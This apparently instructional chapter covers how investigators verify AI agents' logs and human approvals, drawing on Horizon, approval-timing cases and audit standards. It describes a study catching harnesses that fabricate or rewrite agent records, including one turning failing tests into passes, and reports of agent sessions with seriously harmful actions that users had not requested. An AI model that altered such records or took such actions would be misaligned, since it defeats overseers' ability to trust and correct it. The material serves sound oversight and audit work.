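Here is an invented example for 12 November:

| Reference | Agent's log | Bank statement | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-301 | Hartwell Packaging, £18,400 | Hartwell Packaging, £18,400 | The records agree |
| P-302 | Dunmore Print, £2,150 | Dunmore Print, £2,510 | The amounts differ |
| P-303 | Calder Freight, £960 | No entry | The payment failed, is still pending, or never existed |
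| P-304 | No entry | Vale Supplies, £600 | The log omits it, or someone else paid from the account |
| Total | £21,510 | £21,510 | The totals agree |

An investigator who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong, because the three discrepancies cancel out. One who started from the log and looked for each entry in the bank statement would miss the payment to Vale Supplies. Checking from the log to the outside record tests what auditors call occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and checking from the outside record to the log tests what they call completeness.

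A finance ledger that imports the agent's log each night is not an independent check on that log, because the two will always agree. Receipts from the service that received the agent's request are better, since the agent did not write them. But *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes such receipts, cautions that a set of valid receipts may be incomplete, because the log that stores them can omit some when queried. It offers three remedies: a signed statement from the log that the answer is exhaustive, a download of the whole log, or copies of each receipt in several independent logs.

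Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on agents. Their second writer, a program outside the harness's control, kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process that started on the machine, and every file that changed. Items only in the ledger were omissions from the harness's record, and items only in the record were fabrications or rewrites.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed their rules before any of the records existed and then ran three harnesses 84 times with a model from a third company. They altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In 15 of the unaltered records, it correctly reported missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had dropped.

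In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but at first it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. In most of those 37, the harness had recorded a final tool output that never goes back to the model, so the ledger of messages did not contain it. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one clean record, but they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. Anyone reconciling two systems for the first time will probably find similar harmless differences and need time to explain them.

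A ledger of messages can also contain false information if the harness gives that information to the model and records it. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a harness change any failing test result to a pass before the model saw it. Eleven of these runs had a failing result to change, and the ledger revealed the change in all 11 because it also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it, so the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test. Each copy was identical to the ledger's.

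The study covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so its detection rates may not carry over to payments or medical records.

### Horizon: records held against named people

The Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system for sales and accounts, across its branches in 2000. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, designed and ran it. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract. Every four or five weeks they had to show that their cash and stock matched Horizon's figures, and the Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette.

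Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Mr Justice Fraser (2019) found that software errors could make a branch's accounts wrong, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts from outside the branch. He did not decide what had caused any individual claimant's losses. Software errors and remote changes need separate treatment because nobody chooses the figure that an error produces, whereas a remote change is the deliberate act of someone other than the subpostmaster.

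**Software errors.** On 2 March 2010, a subpostmaster tried to move £4,000 from one stock of cash in the branch to another, and the system crashed. Horizon recorded £4,000 leaving the first stock and £8,000 arriving in the second, so the branch appeared to have lost £4,000. Fujitsu's engineers never fully explained the fault. At one point a member of staff recorded its cause as "General – User", although Fraser found nothing to suggest the user had caused it.

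Another error is named after the Callendar Square branch, where staff in 2005 re-entered transactions because the first entries had not appeared on the system. Transfers between stocks also doubled, and the branch ended up £6,414.46 short. Fujitsu had logged related faults since 2002.

The Post Office's own expert, Dr Worden, accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. Fraser concluded that errors had caused discrepancies "on numerous occasions". He described the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, as "not remotely robust", but noted that the experts agreed the version in use since 2017 was relatively robust.

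Horizon had strong integrity controls for most of this time. *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017), written by a Fujitsu engineer, describes the controls in the version that replaced the original in 2010. The branch counter signed every message that could affect the accounts and gave it a sequence number. Overnight, the system copied the day's messages into files and sealed each file with a cryptographic check. Anyone retrieving the files could verify the seals and signatures and look for missing or duplicate numbers.

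These controls protected a message only after the counter had sent it. If the counter software produced an incorrect message, the system would still sign, number and seal it. In the £4,000 case, the numbering also failed. Fujitsu's records contain duplicate sequence numbers, which one of its witnesses said the database should never have allowed.

Double-entry bookkeeping offered only limited protection against errors. In Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019), Worden explains that a mistake in one column is quickly visible because the columns no longer balance. But if the system records a complete transaction twice, the columns still balance, and someone has to compare the accounts with external reality, such as the cash in the till, to find the error.

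After a BBC *Panorama* programme in August 2015, the Post Office said publicly that there was "no evidence that faults with the computer system caused money to go missing" at the branches in question, but that there was evidence of user actions, including dishonesty. Fraser held that the statement about the system was factually incorrect where it conflicted with his findings. In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors still gave human error or dishonesty in branches as the most likely cause of shortfalls. According to a later internal paper, the Post Office told its board that same month that its IT was "not fit for purpose".

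**Entries by support staff.** According to Jenkins, the original Horizon software did not let anyone change or delete a stored message, but support staff with enough access could inject new ones at the data centre. In November 2007, the system recorded a branch's sale of 1,000 US dollars without the matching payment. With the Post Office's approval, Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite message to cancel it. Fujitsu recorded that the branch did not know, and that "it's best that the branch is not advised". The branch then showed a loss of $1,000, which Fujitsu recorded as genuine, but Fraser found that the correction had caused it.

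In the version introduced in 2010, the main risk came from a database role called APPSUP, which the experts agreed let anyone who held it do almost anything to the data. Fujitsu's rules reserved the role for emergencies, but the whole specialist support team had it for years. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. Most of those uses may have been routine support that changed no transaction. Nobody can now establish how many did change one, because Fujitsu kept no log of these users before 2009 and, until July 2015, logged only when they signed on and off.

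The sources conflict on whose identity the remote entries carried. Jenkins wrote that a message injected at the data centre would have a server's number (32 to 63) instead of a branch counter's number (1 to 31), and that this would be clearly visible in any audit extract. But by the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses had accepted the account of Richard Roll, a former support worker, and one of them confirmed that injected transactions would look as though the subpostmaster had made them. Jenkins and the witness may have been describing different methods. Jenkins's note also mentions messages injected at a branch counter, which would presumably have had that counter's number.

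The Post Office's position on remote access was narrower by the time of the trial. In a briefing on the claimants' expert evidence, Womble Bond Dickinson's *Coyne 2 Report — Remote Access*, its solicitors set out that position for each method:

| Method | The Post Office's position | What Fraser found |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting transactions at the data centre (original Horizon) | Possible, but with only one known example of changed transaction data | Fujitsu could do this without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent |
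| Rebuilding a branch's data from a copy | Possible, but only to restore the same data | Fujitsu could do this without knowledge or consent |
| Using a special tool to insert a balancing transaction (from 2010) | It happened once | One documented use, with the subpostmaster's consent, but other roles were far more powerful |
| Using privileged database access (from 2010) | Theoretically possible, with no evidence that it changed transaction data | The controls were inadequate, and the logs could not show how often staff changed data |

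Fraser also rejected the Post Office's case that its own staff could not insert transactions. Staff with a role called Global User could do so without the subpostmaster's consent, though only from inside the branch.

Subpostmasters had to compare their cash with Horizon's figure every day, so Jenkins thought that manipulation would be discovered quickly. They did find differences this way, but further evidence was needed to show which record was wrong. The Post Office generally assumed that Horizon was right and that the money was missing. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and the limited data they had could not reveal faults in the central systems. The keystroke records were in audit data that the Post Office itself had to request from Fujitsu, under a contract that set charges for such requests.

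Someone who disputes a log entry today, or has to judge one, should ask for the kinds of evidence that subpostmasters lacked:

- a list of every role that could add or change records, including roles held by suppliers
- logs of what the people in those roles did, and not only of when they signed in
- requests for corrections to the account in question
- the supplier's records of known faults in the version then in use
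- the original messages, and an outside record to compare them with

### The presumption that computers work correctly

In English criminal cases, courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it worked.

The earlier rule was stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer was inadmissible as proof of its contents unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law, recommended abolishing the rule in 1997. According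 to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had also wanted it abolished, and there was concern that prosecutions might fail merely because they did not meet the rule's "technical requirements".

The case for the presumption is mainly about cost and delay. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) notes that computer evidence is now common in prosecutions for fraud and sexual offences, and in the very large number of driving cases. Section 69, read literally today, might cover every text message and email. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the justice ministry's view that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. Most devices do work, and it is reasonable to save expert evidence for cases where there is real doubt.

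However, a defendant may be unable to raise a doubt without access to the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that evidence to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available otherwise. In the Horizon litigation, for example, Fujitsu held the records of known errors and produced several thousand of them only during and after the 2019 trial, to claimants who had lawyers and an expert. A subpostmaster defending a criminal charge alone would have had little chance of getting them.

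It is less clear how far the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a Post Office Scandal article critical of the rule, says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may still have influenced what lawyers thought they had to prove. The justice ministry also says in a UK government press release that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court about its system, but would put more onus on that party to show that the evidence can stand up to scrutiny.

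The presumption that a computer was working is also not evidence of who made an entry. If a member of Fujitsu's staff injected a transaction and Horizon stored it correctly, Horizon was working. The finance system was also working when an agent used Okafor's credential and it recorded the Hartwell payment. Section 69 came closer to addressing this problem because it required proof about improper use as well as faults.

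The government's call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025 and covered criminal cases in England and Wales. It proposed that any reform should apply to software-generated evidence, including accounts from systems like Horizon, but not to breathalyser readings or to material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. A company's payment log would probably fall within the reform, but an email in which Okafor approved the payment would not.

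Peers tried to change the law sooner. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that a way forward might be possible (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). On 10 March she proposed a version that would have abolished the presumption and left the details of how to challenge computer evidence to rules of court (Parallel Parliament). Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". In September 2026 the government was still promising, on its page about the call for evidence, to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

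## Testing whether the approver reviewed the action

Even if the log is complete and Okafor approved every payment in it, she may not have looked at any of them. Some rules, such as California's SB 1120, require a review of each case, but logs rarely have a field that shows whether one took place. An investigator can measure how long the approver had each item open, or compare the number of approvals with the hours she had. A third option is a seeded test, in which someone places known bad items among real ones to see whether the approver rejects them.

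### A lawsuit approved in four seconds

In October 2011, the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Software and staff who were not lawyers had prepared the complaint that started the lawsuit. The only lawyer involved was Ralph Gulko, who worked through a queue of complaints on two screens. One showed the complaint and the other a summary of the debtor's details, with any warnings from earlier checks. If nothing looked wrong, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature.

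The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. Bock sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law against deceptive debt collection. He argued that the signature falsely implied that a lawyer had reviewed the case.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) held that a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted or carefully reviewed it and made reasonable inquiries into the claim. Otherwise the complaint is misleading, even if the debtor owes the full amount, because the signature misrepresents the lawyer's involvement. McNulty set no minimum review time and accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how much review is enough, but he wrote that a four-second scan did not meet the standard, whatever it was.

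There was other evidence besides the time. The complaint began by stating that the firm's client, Midland Funding, now owned Bock's account, but nobody at the firm had seen the agreement that transferred the account to Midland, or Bock's contract with the bank. The firm relied on its earlier checks, which mostly covered basic details such as addresses and bankruptcies. McNulty held that these checks could not replace the lawyer's own review, whatever they covered. He might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned what was in the documents in some other way. An investigator should therefore find out what the approver already knew when the item opened.

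The parties agreed on damages of $1,000, the legal maximum, and the firm appealed. In July 2016 the appeals court set the judgment aside and asked McNulty to decide whether Bock's harm was concrete enough for him to sue, a requirement the Supreme Court had just tightened. The appeals court did not rule on whether four seconds of review was enough. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that the law gave Bock a substantive right not to be misled, and restored the judgment.

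### Three minutes for a search warrant

De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley measured how long judges in Utah take to decide whether police may carry out a search (*Unwarranted Warrants?*, *Harvard Law Review*, 2025). An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, through an online system. To approve the search, the judge must find probable cause, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The system records to the second when the judge first opens the affidavit and when the judge decides. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time. Without that time, they could not have separated how long the judge spent reading the affidavit from how long it waited in the queue.

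A study of more than 33,000 applications to judges from March 2017 to January 2020 found that the median review took three minutes and three seconds. Judges gave one in ten approvals within a minute. They approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

When the researchers showed judges and lawyers these results, many replied that some warrants need very little reading. A warrant to test a driver's blood for alcohol, for example, follows a standard form. Police may also submit several nearly identical affidavits about one group of suspects, or resubmit one after fixing a single fault. The researchers removed each of these types in turn:

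| Approved warrants included | Median review time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| All except drink-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Only those without a near-identical counterpart | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

None of these changes made much difference. The researchers also compared review times with affidavit length. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult a little over four minutes to read. Judges may read legal documents much faster, so the researchers tried speeds of up to 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, a substantial share of approvals came too quickly for the judge to have read the whole affidavit. Counting only the facts of the case, without standard wording or the officer's career history, cut the median to 465 words, but many approvals were still too quick.

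Judges also spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Length mattered more after the researchers controlled for judge, district and type of warrant. Every 600 extra words then added about a minute, which is close to the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

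Denials took a median of 6:54, more than twice as long as approvals. In principle, denials could be quicker, because a judge can stop reading after finding that one essential element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges start out expecting to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges also have to give a reason when they deny a warrant, which may explain part of the difference.

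The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take, so they also read some of the approved warrants. In a random sample of 231, most seemed justified, but several had weak grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One affidavit of nearly 2,700 words asked for permission to search at night without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Finishing it in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no person or address and allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who read the warrant would have noticed it.

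### Timing an approval

The time test is much better at disproving a review than at proving one. Okafor can't have read a four-page invoice if the Hartwell request was open for only six seconds, but if it was open for twenty minutes, she may have been reading it or doing something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits for the same reason.

To time an approval, an investigator can follow these steps:

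1. Find the moment when the system displayed the item to the approver. The time when it entered her queue is not a substitute.
2. Subtract that from the time of her decision, and treat the result as the longest she could have spent on it in that session.
3. Check whether other items were open at the same time, and whether the clock restarts if she loses her connection. Some Utah judges reported that the software had thrown them out in the middle of a review, though the researchers found no sign that this had shortened the recorded times.
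4. List what the rule required her to examine, and estimate the least time this would take someone who knows the work. The investigator can ask a few experienced colleagues to do it.
5. Look for earlier work on the same item, such as opening the invoice that morning.
6. Compare the result with her times for other items, including those she rejected.

Step 5 may matter more than the time spent on the approval screen. If the document system shows that Okafor opened invoice 20417 at 10:15 and kept it open for several minutes, six seconds in the afternoon is enough to confirm a decision she had already made. If she never opened the invoice there, even a longer time on the approval screen would be weak evidence that she reviewed it, unless someone had given her a copy.

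### Comparing approvals with hours

Many systems don't record when an approver opens an item, and an approver who signs a batch may not open the items at all. The investigator can still compare the number of approvals with the approver's working time. If a proper review takes at least *t* minutes and the approver had *h* hours, she can have reviewed no more than 60*h*/*t* items. In an eight-hour day, someone who needs ten minutes for each complaint can review 48. If Gulko worked eight hours without a break on 20 October 2011, he had an average of 43 seconds for each of his 673 complaints.

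The insurer Cigna is a much larger example. In 2023, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. According to former employees, software picks out claims that do not match the list, and the company's doctors then sign the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it takes "all of 10 seconds" to sign 50 at a time.

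Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If a doctor needed five minutes to review a claim, 100 hours would be enough for 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. The 1.2 seconds is an average, and a doctor who signed 50 denials together may not have looked at any of them individually.

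A spreadsheet attributed about 60,000 denials in one month to one doctor. A doctor who spent 160 hours that month on denials alone would have had under ten seconds for each. At five minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 31 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would require hiring many more doctors.

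Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews take place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet. In its reply to a lawsuit by customers, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, both to help pay claims and to determine whether care was medically necessary.

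The customers argue that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, one of Cigna's doctors. Cigna answered that it had kept this promise because its doctors use PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which he said did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let some of the customers continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

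The ruling interprets the plans but does not establish how the doctors worked, because at that stage a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California did decide one factual question in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that three of the six customers' claims had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that there were no such letters for these three. The three customers offered no evidence to the contrary, so they could not sue over the use of PxDx. A capacity test may show that doctors cannot have reviewed most of the claims in a system, but each customer still has to show that her own claim was among them.

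The case has not reached trial, which the court has scheduled for 30 November 2027. In August 2026 lawyers for the two sides reported in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the two remaining customers may represent a wider group. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

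An approver can pass the capacity test easily and still not review anything. The judges in the Utah study each handled an average of 281 applications in nearly three years. At the median pace, that is about 14 hours of work, so the number of warrants alone does not explain the short reviews. But the judges had other urgent duties during their weeks on call. An investigator should subtract meetings, leave and other tasks from an approver's available hours.

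### Planting a dangerous command

A seeded test measures directly whether approvers reject bad items. Anthropic ran a large one on Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the results. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether most commands may run.

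Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

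The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected six that the check would have allowed. So 110 commands, about one in ten, would have got past both. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

Several features of the design limit what the experiment can show about other approvers:

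- The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. She might also know the project well and trust the agent more.
- They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This may have made them more careful than usual.
- Each tester saw one planted command, so the result describes the group and can't identify the careful testers.
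- People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect who got that far rather than fatigue.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. Testers would probably have missed more of them if they had been subtle.
- Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

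Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. Even so, 13.6% is so low that these limits would have to have distorted it greatly for the testers to count as reliable reviewers.

The company also examined real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is limited because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky projects, and because a language model graded the sessions.

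### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many are clicking without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users review the requests. If three requests in every hundred are bad, a perfect reviewer and someone who rejects three at random both approve 97.

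Police officers know what judges look for and may submit few applications that deserve to fail, which could also explain Gulko's approval rate of 98.5% and the Utah judges' 98%. A very low rejection rate is a good reason to run further tests, but it is not enough to conclude that the approver didn't review the actions.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. This is weaker evidence that they check plans for danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

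The 97% also excludes commands that triggered no prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed certain commands in advance, and some of these rules covered almost any command. Before testing whether a user reviewed a command, an investigator should confirm that the software showed the user a prompt for it.

How much an approval proves depends on the share of bad items the approver rejects. Take 10,000 actions of which 100 are bad, and suppose that the approver never rejects a good one:

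| Share of bad actions rejected | Bad actions approved | Odds that an approved action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 95 | 104 to 1 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 86 | 115 to 1 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 83 | 119 to 1 |
| 89% (automated check) | 11 | about 900 to 1 |

An approval multiplies the odds that an action is safe by the ratio of the share of good actions approved to the share of bad actions approved. For the testers as a group, this ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. In the example, an approval raises the chance that an action is safe from 99% to 99.1%. If half of all actions were bad, it would raise the chance from 50% to about 54%. The gain is smaller if the approver also rejects some good actions, and the same correction applies to the figure for the automated check.

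An investigator should not apply these numbers to Okafor, who approves payments rather than commands and works for her own company. The numbers show why the investigator needs Okafor's own rejection rate, or at least the rate for people doing the same job, before treating her approval as evidence that a payment was correct.

### Running a seeded test

A company can test its own approvers in much the same way:

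1. Choose errors that the approver is supposed to catch. For Okafor, these might be an invoice with a new bank account, a duplicate, and an amount that differs from the purchase order.
2. Make sure that the screen and the linked documents contain enough information to reveal each error.
3. Block the planted items from taking effect, whatever the approver decides.
4. Place them among real items at unpredictable points, including late in long sessions.
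5. Count how many she rejects, and also how many genuine items she rejects by mistake.
6. Report the results by type of error, because someone who always notices a wrong amount may never check a bank account.

The company should also tell staff that it runs these tests, without saying when. It needs a fairly large number of planted items to judge one person. If Okafor rejects nine of ten planted items, her true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

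A seeded test also measures an approver's care only while it runs. If Okafor does well on a test in January, this is some evidence that she was careful in November, but she may have become more careful once the investigation began. A test from before the dispute is much more useful, provided the queue and the screen were the same as on the day of the payment.

### When a quick approval is enough

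People who approve things quickly often have a reasonable defence. An experienced manager can check a familiar supplier and an expected amount in a few seconds, and may have little left to find once software has removed the obvious errors. Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that its staff and computers had already screened them. Muney made a similar argument for PxDx, which he said identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Requiring ten minutes for every item would waste a lot of time and might make people less attentive to the items that need close review.

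The defence works if the earlier checks covered whatever the approver did not. Suppose the finance system compares every invoice with its purchase order and refuses any payment to a bank account changed in the past month. Okafor then needs to check only for other problems, such as goods that never arrived. If she follows deliveries closely, she might do that for 140 payments in ten minutes. Ten minutes would be far too short if nobody had checked the bank accounts. At Pressler, neither the lawyer nor the earlier checks had covered who owned the debt.

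Good filtering does not satisfy a rule that requires a particular person's judgement. If a plan promises a decision by a medical director, accurate software does not fulfil that promise, just as McNulty did not count the work of Pressler's staff as a lawyer's review. In such cases the software's accuracy may be good evidence that the decision was right, but the approver's signature adds very little to that evidence.

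A seeded test can also help defend an approver. If Okafor takes four seconds per payment and still rejects nearly all the planted errors, her speed is no reason to doubt her reviews. The test can also identify an approver who misses most of the errors despite spending three minutes on each payment, which timing alone would not reveal.

### What the approver understood

None of these tests shows what the approver understood. A developer may reject a planted command because she recognises the word "delete", without knowing what the rest of it would do. Okafor may study the Hartwell invoice for ten minutes and still believe it is for packaging the company has received, when it is for an order a colleague cancelled. She would have reviewed the payment and decided to make it, but no time stamp or error rate would reveal her mistake.

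Asking the approver what she checked can help, but by then she knows the payment is in dispute, and she may sincerely remember checking more than she did. Notes or questions she wrote before approving it are better evidence. If she asked the warehouse whether the packaging had arrived, her message shows what she was thinking about, and the reply shows what she learned.

Records can more easily show what an approver did not know. Gulko's screens did not contain the agreement that transferred Bock's debt, and he had no other involvement in the case, so he could not have known whether the transfer was valid. An investigator can check Okafor's knowledge in the same way, by reconstructing what the system displayed to her and which documents she opened. If the cancellation was only in her colleague's inbox and nobody told her about it, she approved the payment without knowing that the order had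 been cancelled.

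## Weighing the evidence and reporting a conclusion

By this point, an investigator of the Hartwell payment may have a log entry, a bank record, a grant, a reading time and a test result, each of which proves something different. Financial auditors have long had to combine such evidence, because a company's accounts depend on thousands of approvals that the auditors did not see.

### How financial auditors treat a sign-off

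The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of American public companies. At larger companies, these auditors also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The board's report on its 2010 inspections covered 309 of these combined audits. In 46 of them (15%), the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. Auditors often did not adequately test managers' reviews, such as a monthly comparison of spending with the budget.

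*Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (PCAOB, 2013), an alert that the board's staff wrote for auditors, warns that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. An auditor should find out what the reviewer did to identify and investigate problems, and what the outcome was.

In the staff's example, a company has four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares its expenses with the previous year's expenses and the forecast, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor picks some of these reviews, obtains the figures the controller used, and repeats the comparison to see whether the same differences appear. The auditor also considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error, and reads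 the meeting notes to learn what the company did about the differences.

For the Hartwell payment, an auditor would repeat the check Okafor was supposed to make by comparing the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note. If the amounts differ and she approved the payment anyway, her review failed, even if she remembers doing it carefully.

The alert is staff guidance and sets no rules, and its warning concerns managers' reviews of totals, not approvals of single payments. The warning applies well to whether Okafor examined the invoice, but less well to whether she approved the payment. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, gives inspecting records "for evidence of authorization" as its example of inspection used as a test of controls. A reliable approval record can therefore show that someone approved, even if it shows very little about what that person examined.

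### What the current standards require

Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on internal control, an auditor tests whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. The board ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce:

| Test, from weakest to strongest | Applied to Okafor's approvals |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking her how she approves payments |
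| Observation | Watching her approve a batch |
| Inspection | Examining the grants and the documents behind them |
| Re-performance | Repeating her check on payments she approved |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Observation covers only the time the auditor is present, and Okafor may take more care because someone is watching.

The quality of the evidence matters as well as the type of test. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. Two thousand "Approved by" fields that software filled in automatically are therefore no better evidence of human approval than one.

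Paragraph .10A, a recent addition to AS 1105, applies to the bank's file if the company provides it electronically. The auditor must understand where the file came from and how the company received and stored it, then test whether the company modified it or test the controls that would prevent modification. The change applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

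Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026. They change a paragraph on planning and add one at the end, but leave the tests above unchanged. QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' own quality control, takes effect the same day. Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes* that the Securities and Exchange Commission has approved late amendments to QC 1000 without moving that date.

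Auditors of American public companies must follow these standards. Okafor's company may not be an American public company, but the standards are still a good model for anyone who has to judge many approvals.

### Human review of work that AI prepared

COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the internal control framework that companies most commonly use. Its more specific guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), distinguishes between two ways of approving an AI system's work. In one, the system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them using only the system's output, which COSO calls reliance. In the other, the system suggests matches, and an employee repeats the matching for all or some of the items and documents the result.

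A company that relies on the output has to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the company does not rely on the output, the evidence "may be proportionately lower".

This gives companies a reason to claim that their approvers do not rely on the agent. The log would look the same whether or not the claim is true, so an auditor should ask to see the repeated matching before accepting less evidence.

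COSO also recommends attaching a reason to the transaction whenever a person overrides the system, and tracking how often this happens. A recorded override with a specific reason is useful evidence, because the reviewer must have noticed something. For forecasts and other AI-generated analysis, COSO suggests measuring the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. This measure is much weaker, because it would be 100% even if every reviewer signed off without reading.

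The guidance is not binding, and auditors may disagree about how much evidence is enough. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises managers to settle this early with their internal and external auditors. A company that waits until the end of the year may not have kept the records the auditor wants.

### An audit of one quarter

The audit below is an invented example, as are all its figures. Okafor's company closes its quarter on 30 November 2026. Throughout the quarter, its policy has set two requirements for any payment above £10,000 that the agent prepares:

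1. Before release, a named approver must approve the amount and the payee's account through the authorization server, using a passkey. One use of the passkey may cover a list of payments.
2. The approver must first compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note.

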